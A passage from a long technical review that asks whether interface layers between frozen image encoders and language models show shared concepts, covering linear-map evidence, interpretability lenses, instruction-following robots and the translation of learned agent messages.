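BEIT's 31.7% on the questions is about five points below the score with no image at all. Merullo and colleagues suggest that its vectors don't line up well with the categories that words name. That may be right, but accuracy by type of question shows that the pictures did help with some things:

| Question begins | No image | BEIT | NF-ResNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
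| "What animal is" | 10.2% | 16.8% | 28.6% | 63.6% |
| "What sport is" | 22.0% | 36.6% | 36.7% | 67.6% |
| "What room is" | 15.0% | 24.0% | 39.3% | 65.9% |
| "What color is the" | 30.5% | 28.9% | 34.0% | 40.3% |
| "How many" | 33.6% | 18.8% | 34.8% | 23.3% |
| "Is there a" | 60.6% | 60.2% | 61.5% | 58.6% |

There does seem to be a pattern in this breakdown, though they saw no significant one. CLIP's vectors helped greatly with questions about what kind of thing the picture shows, but hurt on counting and on many yes-or-no questions. BEIT's vectors also helped with animals, sports and rooms. BEIT lost almost 15 points on counting, the largest group, with over 20,000 questions. One possible reason is that with the text alone, the model favours common answers such as "2", and the unfamiliar vectors drew it away from them without providing the real number.

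The overall score is therefore a poor guide to what the layer carries. CLIP scores only 3.4 points above the blind model overall but 53 points above it on animals. NF-ResNet, by contrast, seems much better than CLIP at counting, but it beats the blind model by barely a point, so it may not be counting at all.

### From a working map to shared concepts

LiMBeR's results have often been used as evidence that vision and language models learn similar concepts. The argument is that if even a linear map is enough to connect the two models, they must already represent the world in similar ways. Some of the results support this. The map barely worked with an untrained encoder, and the caption score on NoCaps was lower when Merullo and colleagues also trained the CLIP encoder and added trainable layers to GPT-J (38.7) than when they kept both frozen (43.9).

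However, the map itself is large. From BEIT's 1,024 numbers per vector to GPT-J's 4,096, it has about 4.2 million weights, and from CLIP's 3,072 it has 12.6 million. Captions determined all of them. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, state exactly when a linear map can send each concept's vector vᵢ in one model to its vector wᵢ in another. It exists if and only if, for every choice of numbers aᵢ,

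Σ aᵢvᵢ = 0 implies Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0

Any sum that holds among the encoder's concept vectors must also hold among the language model's. For example, if the vector for "zebra" equals the vector for "horse" plus the vector for "stripes" in the encoder, the same must be true in the language model.

If none of the encoder's vectors is a weighted sum of the others, a linear map can send them to any vectors in the language model. A space with 1,024 dimensions can hold up to 1,024 such vectors, so a linear map could match the average vectors of fifty animals to any fifty words, even with "giraffe" and "hamster" swapped. Matching all fifty animals correctly therefore doesn't prove that the encoder and language model share structure, because the map might work as a lookup table. Captions mention far more than a thousand things in many combinations, which makes a pure lookup table harder to maintain, but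 they don't rule out one that covers common words.

A frozen language model can also adapt to inputs unrelated to language. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, froze the main layers of GPT-2 and trained new linear layers at its input and output, along with some small adjustments in between. The trained parts made up less than 0.1% of the weights. The system recognised 98.0% of handwritten digits, correctly sorted 68.2% of small photographs into ten classes, and handled strings of bits and protein sequences. With random weights in place of GPT-2's frozen ones, it still scored 91.7% on the digits and 61.7% on the photographs. Random weights contain no concepts, so most of this success came from the trained layers and the general design.

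Lu and colleagues also reported that the frozen model did about as well as one trained in full. *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that this result depended on an untuned learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step. With better settings, a model trained in full from random weights reached 77.8% on the photographs, compared with 66.3% for the frozen text-trained model and 61.8% for the frozen random one. Learning from text therefore improved the frozen model's score by 4.5 points.

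This weakens the argument from LiMBeR but doesn't defeat it. Lu and colleagues trained an output layer, which could assign any internal pattern to any class. In LiMBeR, the word "zebra" has to come from GPT-J's own frozen output layer, so the map must produce an input that already leads GPT-J to that word.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) pose a more direct challenge in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They used a small trained layer to connect the first part of one vision network to the last part of another. The first network had learned only to tell plain patches of colour apart, and the second to recognise grey handwritten digits. They assigned each digit a colour and trained the layer on the patches, which contained no digits. The joined network scored 100%, while the digit recogniser alone scored 99.0% on real digits. The method also worked when random vectors in ten clusters replaced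 the first network's output.

The layer only had to send each cluster to a place that the second network classifies as the right digit. An interface layer could do the same with the redness unit from the fruit example. If the captions call red fruit "ripe", the layer can turn redness into an input that makes the language model write "ripe", even if neither model connected redness with ripeness beforehand. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026) attributes the problem to the usual test not checking which input changes each network ignores, and proposes a stricter test.

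### Words left out of the captions

If an interface layer is only a lookup table, it should fail on concepts left out of its training captions. Linear maps between English and Spanish word vectors pass this kind of test, since they can translate words that were not used to fit them. Gideoni and colleagues ran the test with images. They chose concepts that an image classifier could recognise and a language model knew, removed them from the captioned data, and then trained an interface layer.

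| System | Concepts left out | Full data |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen image encoder and GPT-2 | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA with seven billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The percentages measure how often the system named the left-out concept in pictures of it. The LLaVA test also involved training small additions to the language model, and it replaced the usual CLIP encoder with one trained only on image classes. The low scores are strong evidence against the idea that the layer learns a general translation between the two models.

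The scoring is strict, though. Given a picture of a pizza, the LLaVA system described a large, round pie with a crust, which counted as a failure. Much of what the encoder had recorded about the pizza evidently reached the language model, but not in a form that led it to the word "pizza". The system also described an umbrella as a colourful kite, which is an understandable mistake. Similarly, BEIT's captions may convey something about the animal without naming it.

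Gideoni and colleagues go further and argue that no linear map could fully align vision and language, however large the models become, because pictures and text contain different information. In one example, two photographs of small birds on branches have nearly identical captions, with a similarity of 0.97, but the pictures have a similarity of −0.06. They also tested analogies such as Paris is to France as London is to the UK. Every text model had the right answer among its ten nearest candidates more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. Countries and capitals are hard to photograph, so this was a difficult test for vision. The results rule out an exact map between the concepts tested, but LiMBeR only needs an approximate one.

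*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* provides evidence on the other side. Besides the vision-language model described earlier, the experimenters used image classifiers that had never received text. They fitted a rotation between a language model and a classifier on nearly 600 class names, leaving out 120 test classes and their close relatives. Rotating the language model's vector for a left-out word into the classifier raised the score of the right class above almost all others. A rotation can't stretch or bend the space, so it is much less able than an ordinary linear map to act as a lookup table.

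The two findings are compatible. This rotation connects vectors chosen for their effect on each model's output, and the experimenters fitted it directly to pairs of words and classes. Caption training does not require a layer to find such a rotation, so the layer may learn a mapping that works only for the words it was trained on. Like NF-ResNet, the classifiers had also learned from human labels, so their categories were not independent of language. Shared structure may well exist, but an interface layer's success is not good evidence that the layer used it.

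Merullo and colleagues found a similar separation when they compared how GPT-J and the encoders arrange ten kinds of animal. The correlations were very low and did not correspond to how well each encoder worked with LiMBeR. An interface layer can evidently carry useful information between spaces whose geometries hardly match.

### A much larger language model

Later systems used far larger language models but kept the interface layer small. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter projector between a frozen encoder and GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. The encoder came from Kimi K2.6, a model that handles pictures and text, so language had probably already shaped the encoder. The projector is a small network rather than a single matrix, so its success is even weaker evidence for linear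 equivalence.

They trained it first on about 131,000 conversations about pictures. A second stage rewarded correct solutions to mathematics problems that GLM-5.2 received only as images of text. For each benchmark, they also ran the same model without the pictures:

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Without pictures | With pictures | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 7.8 |
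| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% | 14.5 |
| BLINK, one picture | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% | 9.2 |
| BLINK, several pictures | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% | 1.8 |

MMMU consists of university-level questions about figures and pictures, and MMMU-Pro is a version whose answers are harder to guess. BLINK tests simple visual judgements, such as which of two points is nearer to the camera. The MMMU score of 71.4% is the highest in the table but the least informative about vision, because GLM-5.2 could get most of it from the text. On BLINK, scores without the pictures are close to chance, so any clear gain must come from the pictures.

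The gains on single-picture tasks were uneven. Pictures added 24.4 points on spatial relations and 20.2 on relative depth, but only 4.1 on locating objects. Among the MMMU subjects, accuracy in Accounting rose from 36.7% to 56.7%, presumably because the pictures contained numbers that the questions didn't repeat. Accuracy in Art fell from 63.3% to 56.7%, but these percentages are consistent with thirty questions per subject, so the drop probably amounts to just two questions.

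When questions included several pictures, GLM-5.2 gained almost nothing from them. It gave no usable answer to 44.5% of these questions, compared with 1.7% without the pictures, and the scoring program replaced each missing answer with a random choice. If those choices were right about as often as chance predicts, the model's own answers were right about 42% of the time, still a small gain. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained only single pictures. But Nemotron-3-Ultra, the other very large model they tested, gained 8.8 points on the same tasks. Unless its training data differed, single-picture training can't be the whole explanation.

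The picture made GLM-5.2 much less accurate on one task, Relative Reflectance, which asks which of two marked points lies on a darker surface, regardless of lighting. The model scored about 42.5% without the picture and 28.4% with it. Lee and colleagues say that the visual information reaches the language model but is overridden by the model's expectations. The scores don't fit that explanation well, since a model that followed its expectations should have scored about the same with or without the picture. Lee and colleagues also suggest that reasoning about the picture led the model to abandon its first answer, which fits the scores better.

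### Which gains are evidence of perception

A gain over the blind control doesn't measure how much visual information the layer carried. With the same encoder and the same kind of projector, Lee and colleagues found that MMMU-Pro accuracy rose from 31.9% with a four-billion-parameter language model to 45.3% with a 14-billion-parameter one, while the blind scores stayed flat. The larger model probably made better use of similar visual information. GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra ended within 0.1 points of each other, which Lee and colleagues took as a sign that the task itself sets a ceiling. Their later test with GLM-5.3 reached 62.9% under slightly different settings, so the task can't have set a firm ceiling at the earlier scores.

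Adding very heavy noise to the pictures cut GLM-5.3's accuracy from 62.7% to 41.3%, almost exactly its score without pictures. This is good evidence that the gain came from what the pictures showed, not merely from having extra vectors in the input. Removing all colour made no clear difference (63.8% against 62.9%). A system could therefore do well on MMMU-Pro without passing on any colour, so its score would be no reason to trust the word "red" in its descriptions. CLIP's ten-point gain on colour questions in LiMBeR is more relevant to that word, although the total score there was much lower.

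The best evidence that the interface layer carries a particular word's meaning is a gain on questions that depend on that word and can't be answered from the text alone. Even such a gain may come from a correlated feature, such as redness for "ripe".

A lack of gain is also hard to interpret, because the encoder may have information that the layer fails to pass on. Lee and colleagues trained the GLM-5.2 projector further on 1,000 examples of one task at a time, with everything else still frozen. Accuracy at matching the same point across two pictures rose from 26.2% to 56.4%. The information must have been in V before this training, and the language model could already use it once it arrived in a suitable form. The system's earlier descriptions were therefore not a full account of the encoder's states.

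## Where in the frozen model an image becomes words

When a system with an interface layer writes "dog", the concept could have come from the encoder, the interface layer or the language model. The encoder may have recognised a dog, or it may have passed on only information about brown fur and a certain outline, which the language model combined several layers later. In that case, "dog" would be the wrong label for the encoder's state.

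In the systems below, the interface layer converts the vector for each patch of the picture separately, so it can't add facts about the picture. If the encoder gives two patches the same vector, the layer's outputs for them are also identical. But the layer determines where each vector falls among the language model's own vectors, and so which word it resembles.

### Four lenses

A language model keeps one vector for each position in its input, and every layer adds to it. A word's first vector comes from a table of input embeddings, with one entry for each item in the vocabulary. After the last layer, a table of output vectors turns the final vector into a score for each possible next word. Image patches skip the input table because their vectors come from the interface layer. Researchers can apply a lens to these image vectors as they enter the language model (called layer 0) or after any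 later layer. The four lenses that matter here differ in what they compare the vector with.

The embedding lens compares the image vector with the model's input embeddings and lists the words whose embeddings are closest in angle. It therefore finds a match only if the image vector resembles a word's embedding before context has changed it.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, scores each word as if the current layer were the last one. It computes u·h, where h is the image vector and u is the word's output vector. This works badly in layers that arrange information differently from the last layer. It can also give the word that would come next instead of the one that is there, as when it gave "potato" for a patch containing the printed word "couch".

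That example comes from *LATENTLENS* (2026), in which Krojer, Nayak and colleagues introduced a third lens, LatentLens. They ran about three million short descriptions of parts of pictures, such as "the door of a pickup truck", through the language model and stored the vectors of individual words at eight layers. LatentLens compares an image vector from any layer with all the stored vectors and returns the nearest words along with their phrases. For a patch showing a building, one of the nearest words was "stories", and its phrase, about a building with many stories, makes clear that the word means floors.

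The Jacobian lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic. For each word and layer, it works out which direction of change in the vector would most raise the word's final score:

v = average of ∂(u·h_final)/∂h

Here h is the vector at the given layer, and h_final is the vector after the last layer. The lens scores the word by v·h.

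A tiny model shows how the Jacobian lens differs from the logit lens. Suppose vectors have only two numbers, the output table scores "grass" by the first number and "dog" by the second, and the remaining layers swap the two numbers. For the vector (3, 1), the logit lens gives "grass" 3 and "dog" 1. But after the swap, "dog" will score higher in the model's output. The Jacobian lens accounts for the swap, so it scores "dog" by the first number and gives it 3.

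### Nothing readable at the input

The first detailed study, *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023), found no words in the image vectors. It used the LiMBeR system, which connects BEIT to GPT-J, so neither main part had learned from both pictures and text. The study applied the embedding lens to the image vectors of 1,000 photographs and used CLIP to score how well the resulting words fitted each photograph. The words scored 19.17 on average, about the same as words found in the same way for random vectors (19.22) and lower than GPT-J's captions (23.62). For one patch of a snowboarder photograph, the nearest vocabulary items were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets".

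Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation into words happens inside GPT-J, so they looked for it there. Each of GPT-J's 28 layers has 16,384 units, and each unit responds to the vector at a position and adds its own fixed vector. To roughly estimate how much each unit contributed to the caption's first noun, they multiplied the unit's activation by the gradient of the noun's score. They then used the output table to read the vector the unit adds.

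Many of the top units added words that fitted the picture. One in layer 14 responds to horses and adds "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Schwettmann and colleagues report that another is most active on areas of water and adds words such as "swimming" and "fishes". They call such units multimodal neurons and found most of the top-scoring ones between layers 5 and 10. GPT-J's weights never changed, so these units had formed during training on text, before GPT-J received any image vectors.

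Switching off up to 6,400 of the top-scoring units, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the noun's probability by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random units in the same layers made almost no difference. Schwettmann and colleagues had chosen the top-scoring units for their estimated effect on that noun, so some drop was expected. Two other checks gave better evidence that the units respond to particular things. The areas where these units were active matched the object's outline better than the active areas of random units did, and units associated with one class of picture were more active for that class than for others.

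However, the words for single units are often imprecise. For one picture, the top units added words for kittens, birds, aircraft, boats and whales. About half of the top-scoring units added mostly word fragments or punctuation.

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) placed the change even later. They trained a linear interface layer between a frozen CLIP encoder and a frozen 26-layer Gemma 2 model. They used sparse autoencoders instead of a lens. These networks rebuild a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each layer had its own dictionary, learned from Gemma's activations on text, with a written description of each direction.

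Venhoff and colleagues measured how accurately these dictionaries could rebuild the image vectors and how many directions this took. They also asked GPT-4o whether the description of any of the three most active directions strongly matched something in the picture. All three measures settled at around layer 18, and they inferred that image vectors do not fit the language model's features in earlier layers.

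Image vectors may also fit poorly in the early layers because each dictionary describes only the text vectors of its own layer. If an image vector at layer 3 resembled the text vectors of layer 12, the layer 3 dictionary would reconstruct it badly, even if the vector already carried a recognisable concept.

### Readable from the start

The results of Krojer and colleagues fit this explanation. They connected each of three frozen language models to each of three frozen encoders, training only the interface layer on long captions, and also tested six finished vision-language models. Averaged over all 15 systems and the layers they examined, LatentLens found readable words for 68% of image vectors, compared with 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens. With LatentLens, most vectors in the nine frozen systems were already readable at layer 0.

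The text vectors closest to an image vector at layer 0 usually came from a middle layer, such as 8 or 16. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. Image vectors in the frozen systems also changed little through the model. Their similarity to their starting point often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers, while for text vectors it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Image vectors therefore seem to enter the model in a form that text reaches only after several layers. If so, Schwettmann and colleagues compared image vectors with text vectors from too early a stage, and Venhoff and colleagues did the same in the early layers.

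Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found something similar by a different method in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which the image vectors skipped the first few layers, and the model's average score on standard tests did not fall.

GPT-5 judged which vectors counted as readable. It received the picture, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the lens's five best words. A vector passed if at least one word named something in the box, an idea connected with it, or something elsewhere in the picture. This rule is lenient, though roughly two thirds to three quarters of the accepted words did name something in the box. Krojer and colleagues also rated 1,020 cases themselves, and GPT-5 agreed with their majority verdict in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So GPT-5 applies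 the rule much as they do, but the rule is still lenient.

LatentLens also has an advantage over the two older lenses because all its words come from descriptions of pictures, and words such as "white" and "background" fit a great many photographs. The older lenses choose from a whole vocabulary, including fragments and punctuation. But the picture vocabulary can't produce high scores by itself. In the system that joins the OLMo language model to CLIP, LatentLens found readable words for only 12% of the vectors after 100 of the 12,000 training steps, compared with 71% at the end.

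The second result is less reassuring. Krojer and colleagues trained another interface layer between the same two models, but only to answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the picture. The share of readable vectors fell by 34 points but was still about 38%. The words that passed were a few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside", and none of the five nearest words matched those from the caption-trained system. So a lens can score 38% with words that give almost no information about the particular picture.

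The same experiment helps show which part supplies the words. The encoder was unchanged, but the words nearest to its patches were specific and fitting only when the interface layer had learned from captions. Repeating the caption training with a different random seed left the share of readable vectors about the same, but on average only 2.5 of the five nearest words stayed the same, and most of the replacements had similar meanings. The same encoder state for a patch might therefore read as "tower" through one interface layer and "belfry" through another.

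### Neighbours that fit every picture

LatentLens did much worse in some layers of three of the finished models: Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 correction, Krojer and colleagues traced these drops to hub neighbours, a few stored text vectors that were nearest to most image vectors whatever the picture showed.

Hubs can arise when image vectors have a large component in common. A text vector that happens to point the same way is then close to all of them, and the differences between images hardly affect the ranking. Subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its spread, separately for image and text vectors, corrected this. The share of readable vectors in the three models then stayed at roughly 50–80% in all layers. The 68% average seems to include these models' uncorrected results, so it is probably a little low.

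The correction favours the method, but it is also a reason to be careful when reading any single vector, because the nearest word may reflect something that all image vectors share. One can test this by checking whether the same word comes up for unrelated pictures.

Some image vectors shouldn't have a reading. Fan and colleagues found that about 40% of those in LLaVA-1.5 were nearly the same for every picture. Under the embedding lens, two groups of them were closest to the fragments "igh" and "jav". Most of the 40% were what Fan and colleagues call dead tokens. The model did slightly better when they removed these, but worse when they removed the same number of other image vectors.

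Fan and colleagues also used a much stricter definition of a correct reading. They took only patches inside the box around a labelled object, and counted a patch as correct only if the embedding lens returned the label itself. About 2% of these patches passed at the input and about 10% after layer 7. "Fur" for a patch on a dog's back would pass with GPT-5 as the judge but fail here. Krojer and colleagues got their 32% with the same lens, so percentages from different papers are hard to compare unless the criterion was the same.

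### "Dog" in the early layers of GLM-5.2

The frozen GLM-5.2 system allows a test at a much larger scale. Lee and colleagues set out two hypotheses. Either the encoder supplies surface features that the language model builds into concepts over its 78 layers, or the encoder and interface layer already deliver the concepts and the language model only translates them into its vocabulary.

The first test used photographs of dogs on grass and compared the scores for "dog" and "grass" on each patch. With the logit lens, "grass" scored higher on nearly every patch in the early layers, and "dog" overtook it on the dog only in the middle layers. That result seems to support the first hypothesis, but with the Jacobian lens, "dog" already scored higher on the dog by layer 12, while "grass" still scored higher on the surrounding grass.

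Comparing two words can mislead if the lens ranks one higher regardless of the picture, so Lee and colleagues compared "dog" with "cat" on six photographs of dogs and six of cats. The Jacobian lens distinguished the animals from the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50, and until about layer 45 it ranked "dog" above "cat" even on the cat photographs.

Lee and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the interface layer's output to separate patches of an object from patches of background. It reached an AUC of 0.96, so it would rank a random object patch above a random background patch 96% of the time. The language model's layers improved on this by at most 0.03. They concluded that the concepts arrive from the interface layer and that the language model translates them.

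The probe is weaker support for this than it may seem, because separating an object from its background doesn't require knowing that the object is a dog. The comparison of dogs and cats is more relevant. The Jacobian lens uses one fixed direction per word at each layer, averaged over 23 pictures, so it can't recognise the animals itself. Whatever separated the dogs from the cats must have been in the image vectors when they arrived, and it must have come from the encoder, because the interface layer handles each patch separately. With only twelve photographs, though, it could have been a feature associated with dogs, such as muzzle shape or an outdoor setting.

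Lee and colleagues found further support by adding the "cat" direction to the image vectors for pictures of dogs, one layer at a time. They tried 12 pictures at two layers each, and the score for "cat" overtook the score for "dog" in at least 22 of the 24 cases. The model's answers also changed to "cat", but it still gave the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases. Other directions of the same strength, including the output vector for "cat", changed at most one answer in 24. Adding the "cat" direction to the words of the question changed none.

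None of this held for the smaller Qwen3 systems, which used the same encoder and kind of interface layer. The Jacobian lens read their early layers poorly, and the same intervention changed at most one answer in 12, even though these systems named the animals correctly. The conclusion therefore applies to GLM-5.2, not to frozen language models in general. Lee and colleagues point out that the systems differ in model family and training as well as size, so size may not be the reason.

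### How much the reference vectors explain

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) add to the evidence that image vectors can be read as words in early layers. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, they studied attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, and looked for those that vision-language models use to read printed words. When they forced these heads to attend to a bird's wing instead of text, the model wrote "feathers". They also combined the heads' weights into a single matrix. Applying this matrix to image vectors before using the logit lens made the vectors readable from layer 0.

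| Study | Language model | What the image vectors were compared with | Where they became readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | GPT-J, 28 layers | Words without context | Not at the input; translating units mostly in layers 5–10 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Gemma 2, 26 layers | Features of text at the same layer | Around layer 18 |
| Krojer and colleagues | Three frozen models and six finished systems | Words in context, from several layers | Mostly at the input |
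| Lee and colleagues | GLM-5.2, 78 layers | Directions that raise a word's final score | Layer 12, or the first layer for dogs against cats |
| Feucht and colleagues | Four finished systems | Output vectors, after the text-reading heads | At the input |

The choice of reference vectors explains much of the disagreement. The best evidence is that both Krojer and colleagues and Lee and colleagues got different answers from the same model when they changed the reference vectors. Lee and colleagues also reproduced the earlier negative result, finding that the average similarity between GLM-5.2's image vectors and their nearest input embeddings was 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors. So the measurement by Schwettmann and colleagues was probably sound, but it didn't show that the concept was missing from the image vectors. Those vectors may already distinguish horses from other things,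 and GPT-J's units may then turn that distinction into the word "horses".

Reference vectors are only part of the explanation. With the embedding lens alone, 34–62% of image vectors were readable in the systems built on OLMo, but less than 20% in those built on Qwen2. Krojer and colleagues did not test GPT-J with BEIT, so those image vectors may really be less word-like than the ones they studied. In the systems Feucht and colleagues used, the image encoders were trained together with the rest of the model, which could itself make the vectors readable early.

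Their comparison with LatentLens is also partly out of date. The two lenses scored about equally on three models, but the new lens scored 40.5 points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Krojer and colleagues later found hub neighbours in some models, including this one, so the correction may remove much of the gap.

### Readable vectors, poor captions

Readable image vectors are not enough for a language model to write good captions. DINOv2, the encoder that learned without any text, produced vectors about as readable as those from CLIP and SigLIP. With Llama 3, LatentLens found readable words for 77% of DINOv2's vectors and 62% of SigLIP's. But captions from the DINOv2 systems scored 4.4 out of 10 on average, while those from the CLIP and SigLIP systems scored 6.8.

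Krojer and colleagues attribute the weaker captions to DINOv2's lack of language training, but this doesn't explain why its vectors are so readable. The words may be right but less specific. On pictures of printed text, LatentLens returned the printed words for CLIP, but generic words such as "screenshot" for DINOv2. Both count as readable, but only the printed words would help a caption. Alternatively, the language model may make little use of what the lens finds. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied whether the readings affect what a system does.

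Feucht and colleagues tested this for their own lens. They removed the direction for "ant" from the image vectors of a close-up photograph and added the one for "iPod". The model then described an iPod resting on a green plant stem, with a "glossy, reddish-brown finish" that evidently came from the ant. So the model uses these directions when it writes. But they had to add the new concept about four times as strongly as the old one had been present, and they changed every layer at once. The experiment therefore doesn't show where in the model the concept is used, or how much the model relies on it at its normal strength.

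When a lens reads a fitting word from an image vector, enough information has reached that point in the model to choose the word over the alternatives the lens was given. A failure shows very little, because another lens may succeed. Neither result distinguishes a concept from whatever usually accompanies it, so a lens could read "ripe" from a vector that carried only redness. Telling them apart again requires pictures in which the two don't occur together.

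Fan and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on colour, using the model's answers instead of a lens. They drew characters small enough to fit inside a single patch and asked the model what colour the characters were. The model was right much less often when the background was a different colour, and its wrong answers tended to be the background colour.

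## Agents that learn words through perception and action

When an agent acts on words, its mistakes show in what it does, whereas a caption can only be compared with a picture. If the agent fetches the red mug whenever someone asks for it, in many different rooms, then something in it connects "red" and "mug" with the right objects. This evidence is weaker if something other than the words could have led the agent to the mug.

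### Following instructions in a simulated world

*Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017) describes an early agent of this kind. The agent received only the pixels of its own view and a written instruction, such as "pick the pink striped ladder". It got a reward of 1 for picking the right object and −1 for picking a wrong one. The wrong objects could include an entirely pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush, so an agent that relied on a single word would often fail.

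When trained on reward alone, the agent did not improve at the basic task even after millions of attempts. The task had two objects in a room and 59 possible one-word instructions. The agent began to learn when it was also trained on other tasks, such as predicting what it would see next and which instruction words went with its current view. Predicting words from a view is close to captioning, so acting was not the only source of the agent's vocabulary.

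Hermann and colleagues then tested the agent on pairs of colour and shape words it had not met together, having held back about 10% of the possible combinations from training. Both objects in each test came from the held-back combinations, so the agent couldn't find the right one by ruling out a familiar object. It succeeded even when it had been trained only on two-word phrases, never on a colour or shape word alone. The agent also applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly. It applied "lighter" and "darker" to new colours less reliably, though well above chance.

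They concluded that the agent had learned abstract meanings and not just pixel patterns. The colour and shape results support this, because a memorised response to a whole phrase would not transfer to a new one. The evidence for "larger" is less clear. In the basic task, the agent started at the same distance from both objects. If the size tests kept that arrangement, the larger object also filled more of the agent's view, and the agent may have learned only to choose the object that did so. Testing with new shapes doesn't remove this correlation, but moving the smaller object close enough to fill more of the view would.

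### When the scene gives the answer away

Hermann's agent needed its instruction because either object in the same room could be the target. Many tests of current robots don't pair the same scene with different instructions. These robots often use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. *LangForce* (2026) trained one such model with the instructions hidden. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version that received them. This is a blind control that removes the words instead of the picture, and it shows that success on these tasks hardly tests whether a model understands the words.

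Other models behave similarly. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that blank instructions barely affected a model's performance on one set of object tasks but made it much worse on long tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model that received "fdsgfdsgsd" made nearly the same movements as when it was asked to put the salad dressing in the basket. When the dressing was gone, the model grasped at the place where it usually stood.

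Results differ between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that two recent models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, react strongly to empty instructions and especially to directional words. They react less to rephrasing, as they should, but also less to the names of objects that aren't present.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) asked robots for an object that was in view but wasn't the scene's usual target. All the systems it tested mostly went for the usual target, even though linear probes could accurately read the requested object from their internal states. So a state labelled "about to pick up the cup" could carry information about the cup even when the robot is about to pick up something else.

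### Translating messages by the beliefs they produce

Agents that train together can also develop messages of their own. In one driving game, two cars that can't see each other exchange vectors to avoid a collision at a crossing. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposes a way to translate such vectors into English without examples of messages paired with English phrases. It treats a message and a phrase as translations of each other if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

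Let xₐ be the speaker's situation, x_b what the listener can observe, and z a message. A listener who knows how often speakers send z in each situation can use Bayes' rule to work out p(xₐ | z, x_b), the probability of each situation given the message. The mismatch between a message z and a phrase z′ is then

q(z, z′) = average over x_b of Σ p(xₐ | z, x_b) log [p(xₐ | z, x_b) / p(xₐ | z′, x_b)]

The sum over the speaker's possible situations is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of beliefs are identical. The average covers the contexts in which speakers would use both z and z′. The translation of z is the phrase with the smallest q.

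Suppose a fruit-picking robot meets only two situations, red ripe fruit and green unripe fruit, and meets them equally often. The listener sees nothing, so there is only one context. The first two columns show, for each situation, how often the robot sends its signal and how often people use each of three phrases.

| Message | Used for red ripe fruit | Used for green unripe fruit | Listener's belief in "red and ripe" | q |
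|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's signal | 90% | 10% | 90% | – |
| "Fruit here" | 60% | 60% | 50% | 0.37 |
| "Ripe" | 18% | 2% | 90% | 0 |
| "Red" | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0 |

Matching the robot's signal to the phrase people use most often in the same situations would select "fruit here". People say it in 60% of the cases where the robot sends its signal, and "ripe" in only 16%. But "fruit here" fails the belief criterion because a listener doesn't learn from it which fruit it is.

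The criterion can't distinguish "ripe" from "red", though, because in this world they lead to the same belief. It corrects for phrases that are merely common, but not for correlations in the situations themselves.

Andreas and colleagues also considered matching messages by the action they lead to. In their example, a listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of a shape. The target is a large hexagon, and the listener's language has only the words "many" and "few" for the number of sides. Matching by action would select "few", which is false of a hexagon but covers only a large shape, so the listener always pulls the right lever. "Many" is true of the hexagon but could lead to the wrong lever because it also covers a small shape. The researchers chose to match messages by the beliefs they produce instead, because they wanted people to understand the agents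 and a false translation would defeat that purpose.

Matching beliefs still partly protects performance. If q is at most D, a listener who acts sensibly on the translation loses at most √(2D) in average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. When D is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. When D is 0.37, the value for "fruit here", the loss could be as high as 0.86, so the guarantee is very weak.

In the driving game, a simulated human listener read the translation of an agent's message and guessed which of two situations the agent had been in. It was right 57% of the time with translations chosen by the belief criterion, 50% with random translations, and 45% with the method based on common phrases. With messages that people had written, it was right 77% of the time. The agents themselves guessed correctly 85% of the time from the untranslated vectors, so the belief criterion's translations conveyed little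 of what the agents' messages contained.

### Agents that can talk about noise

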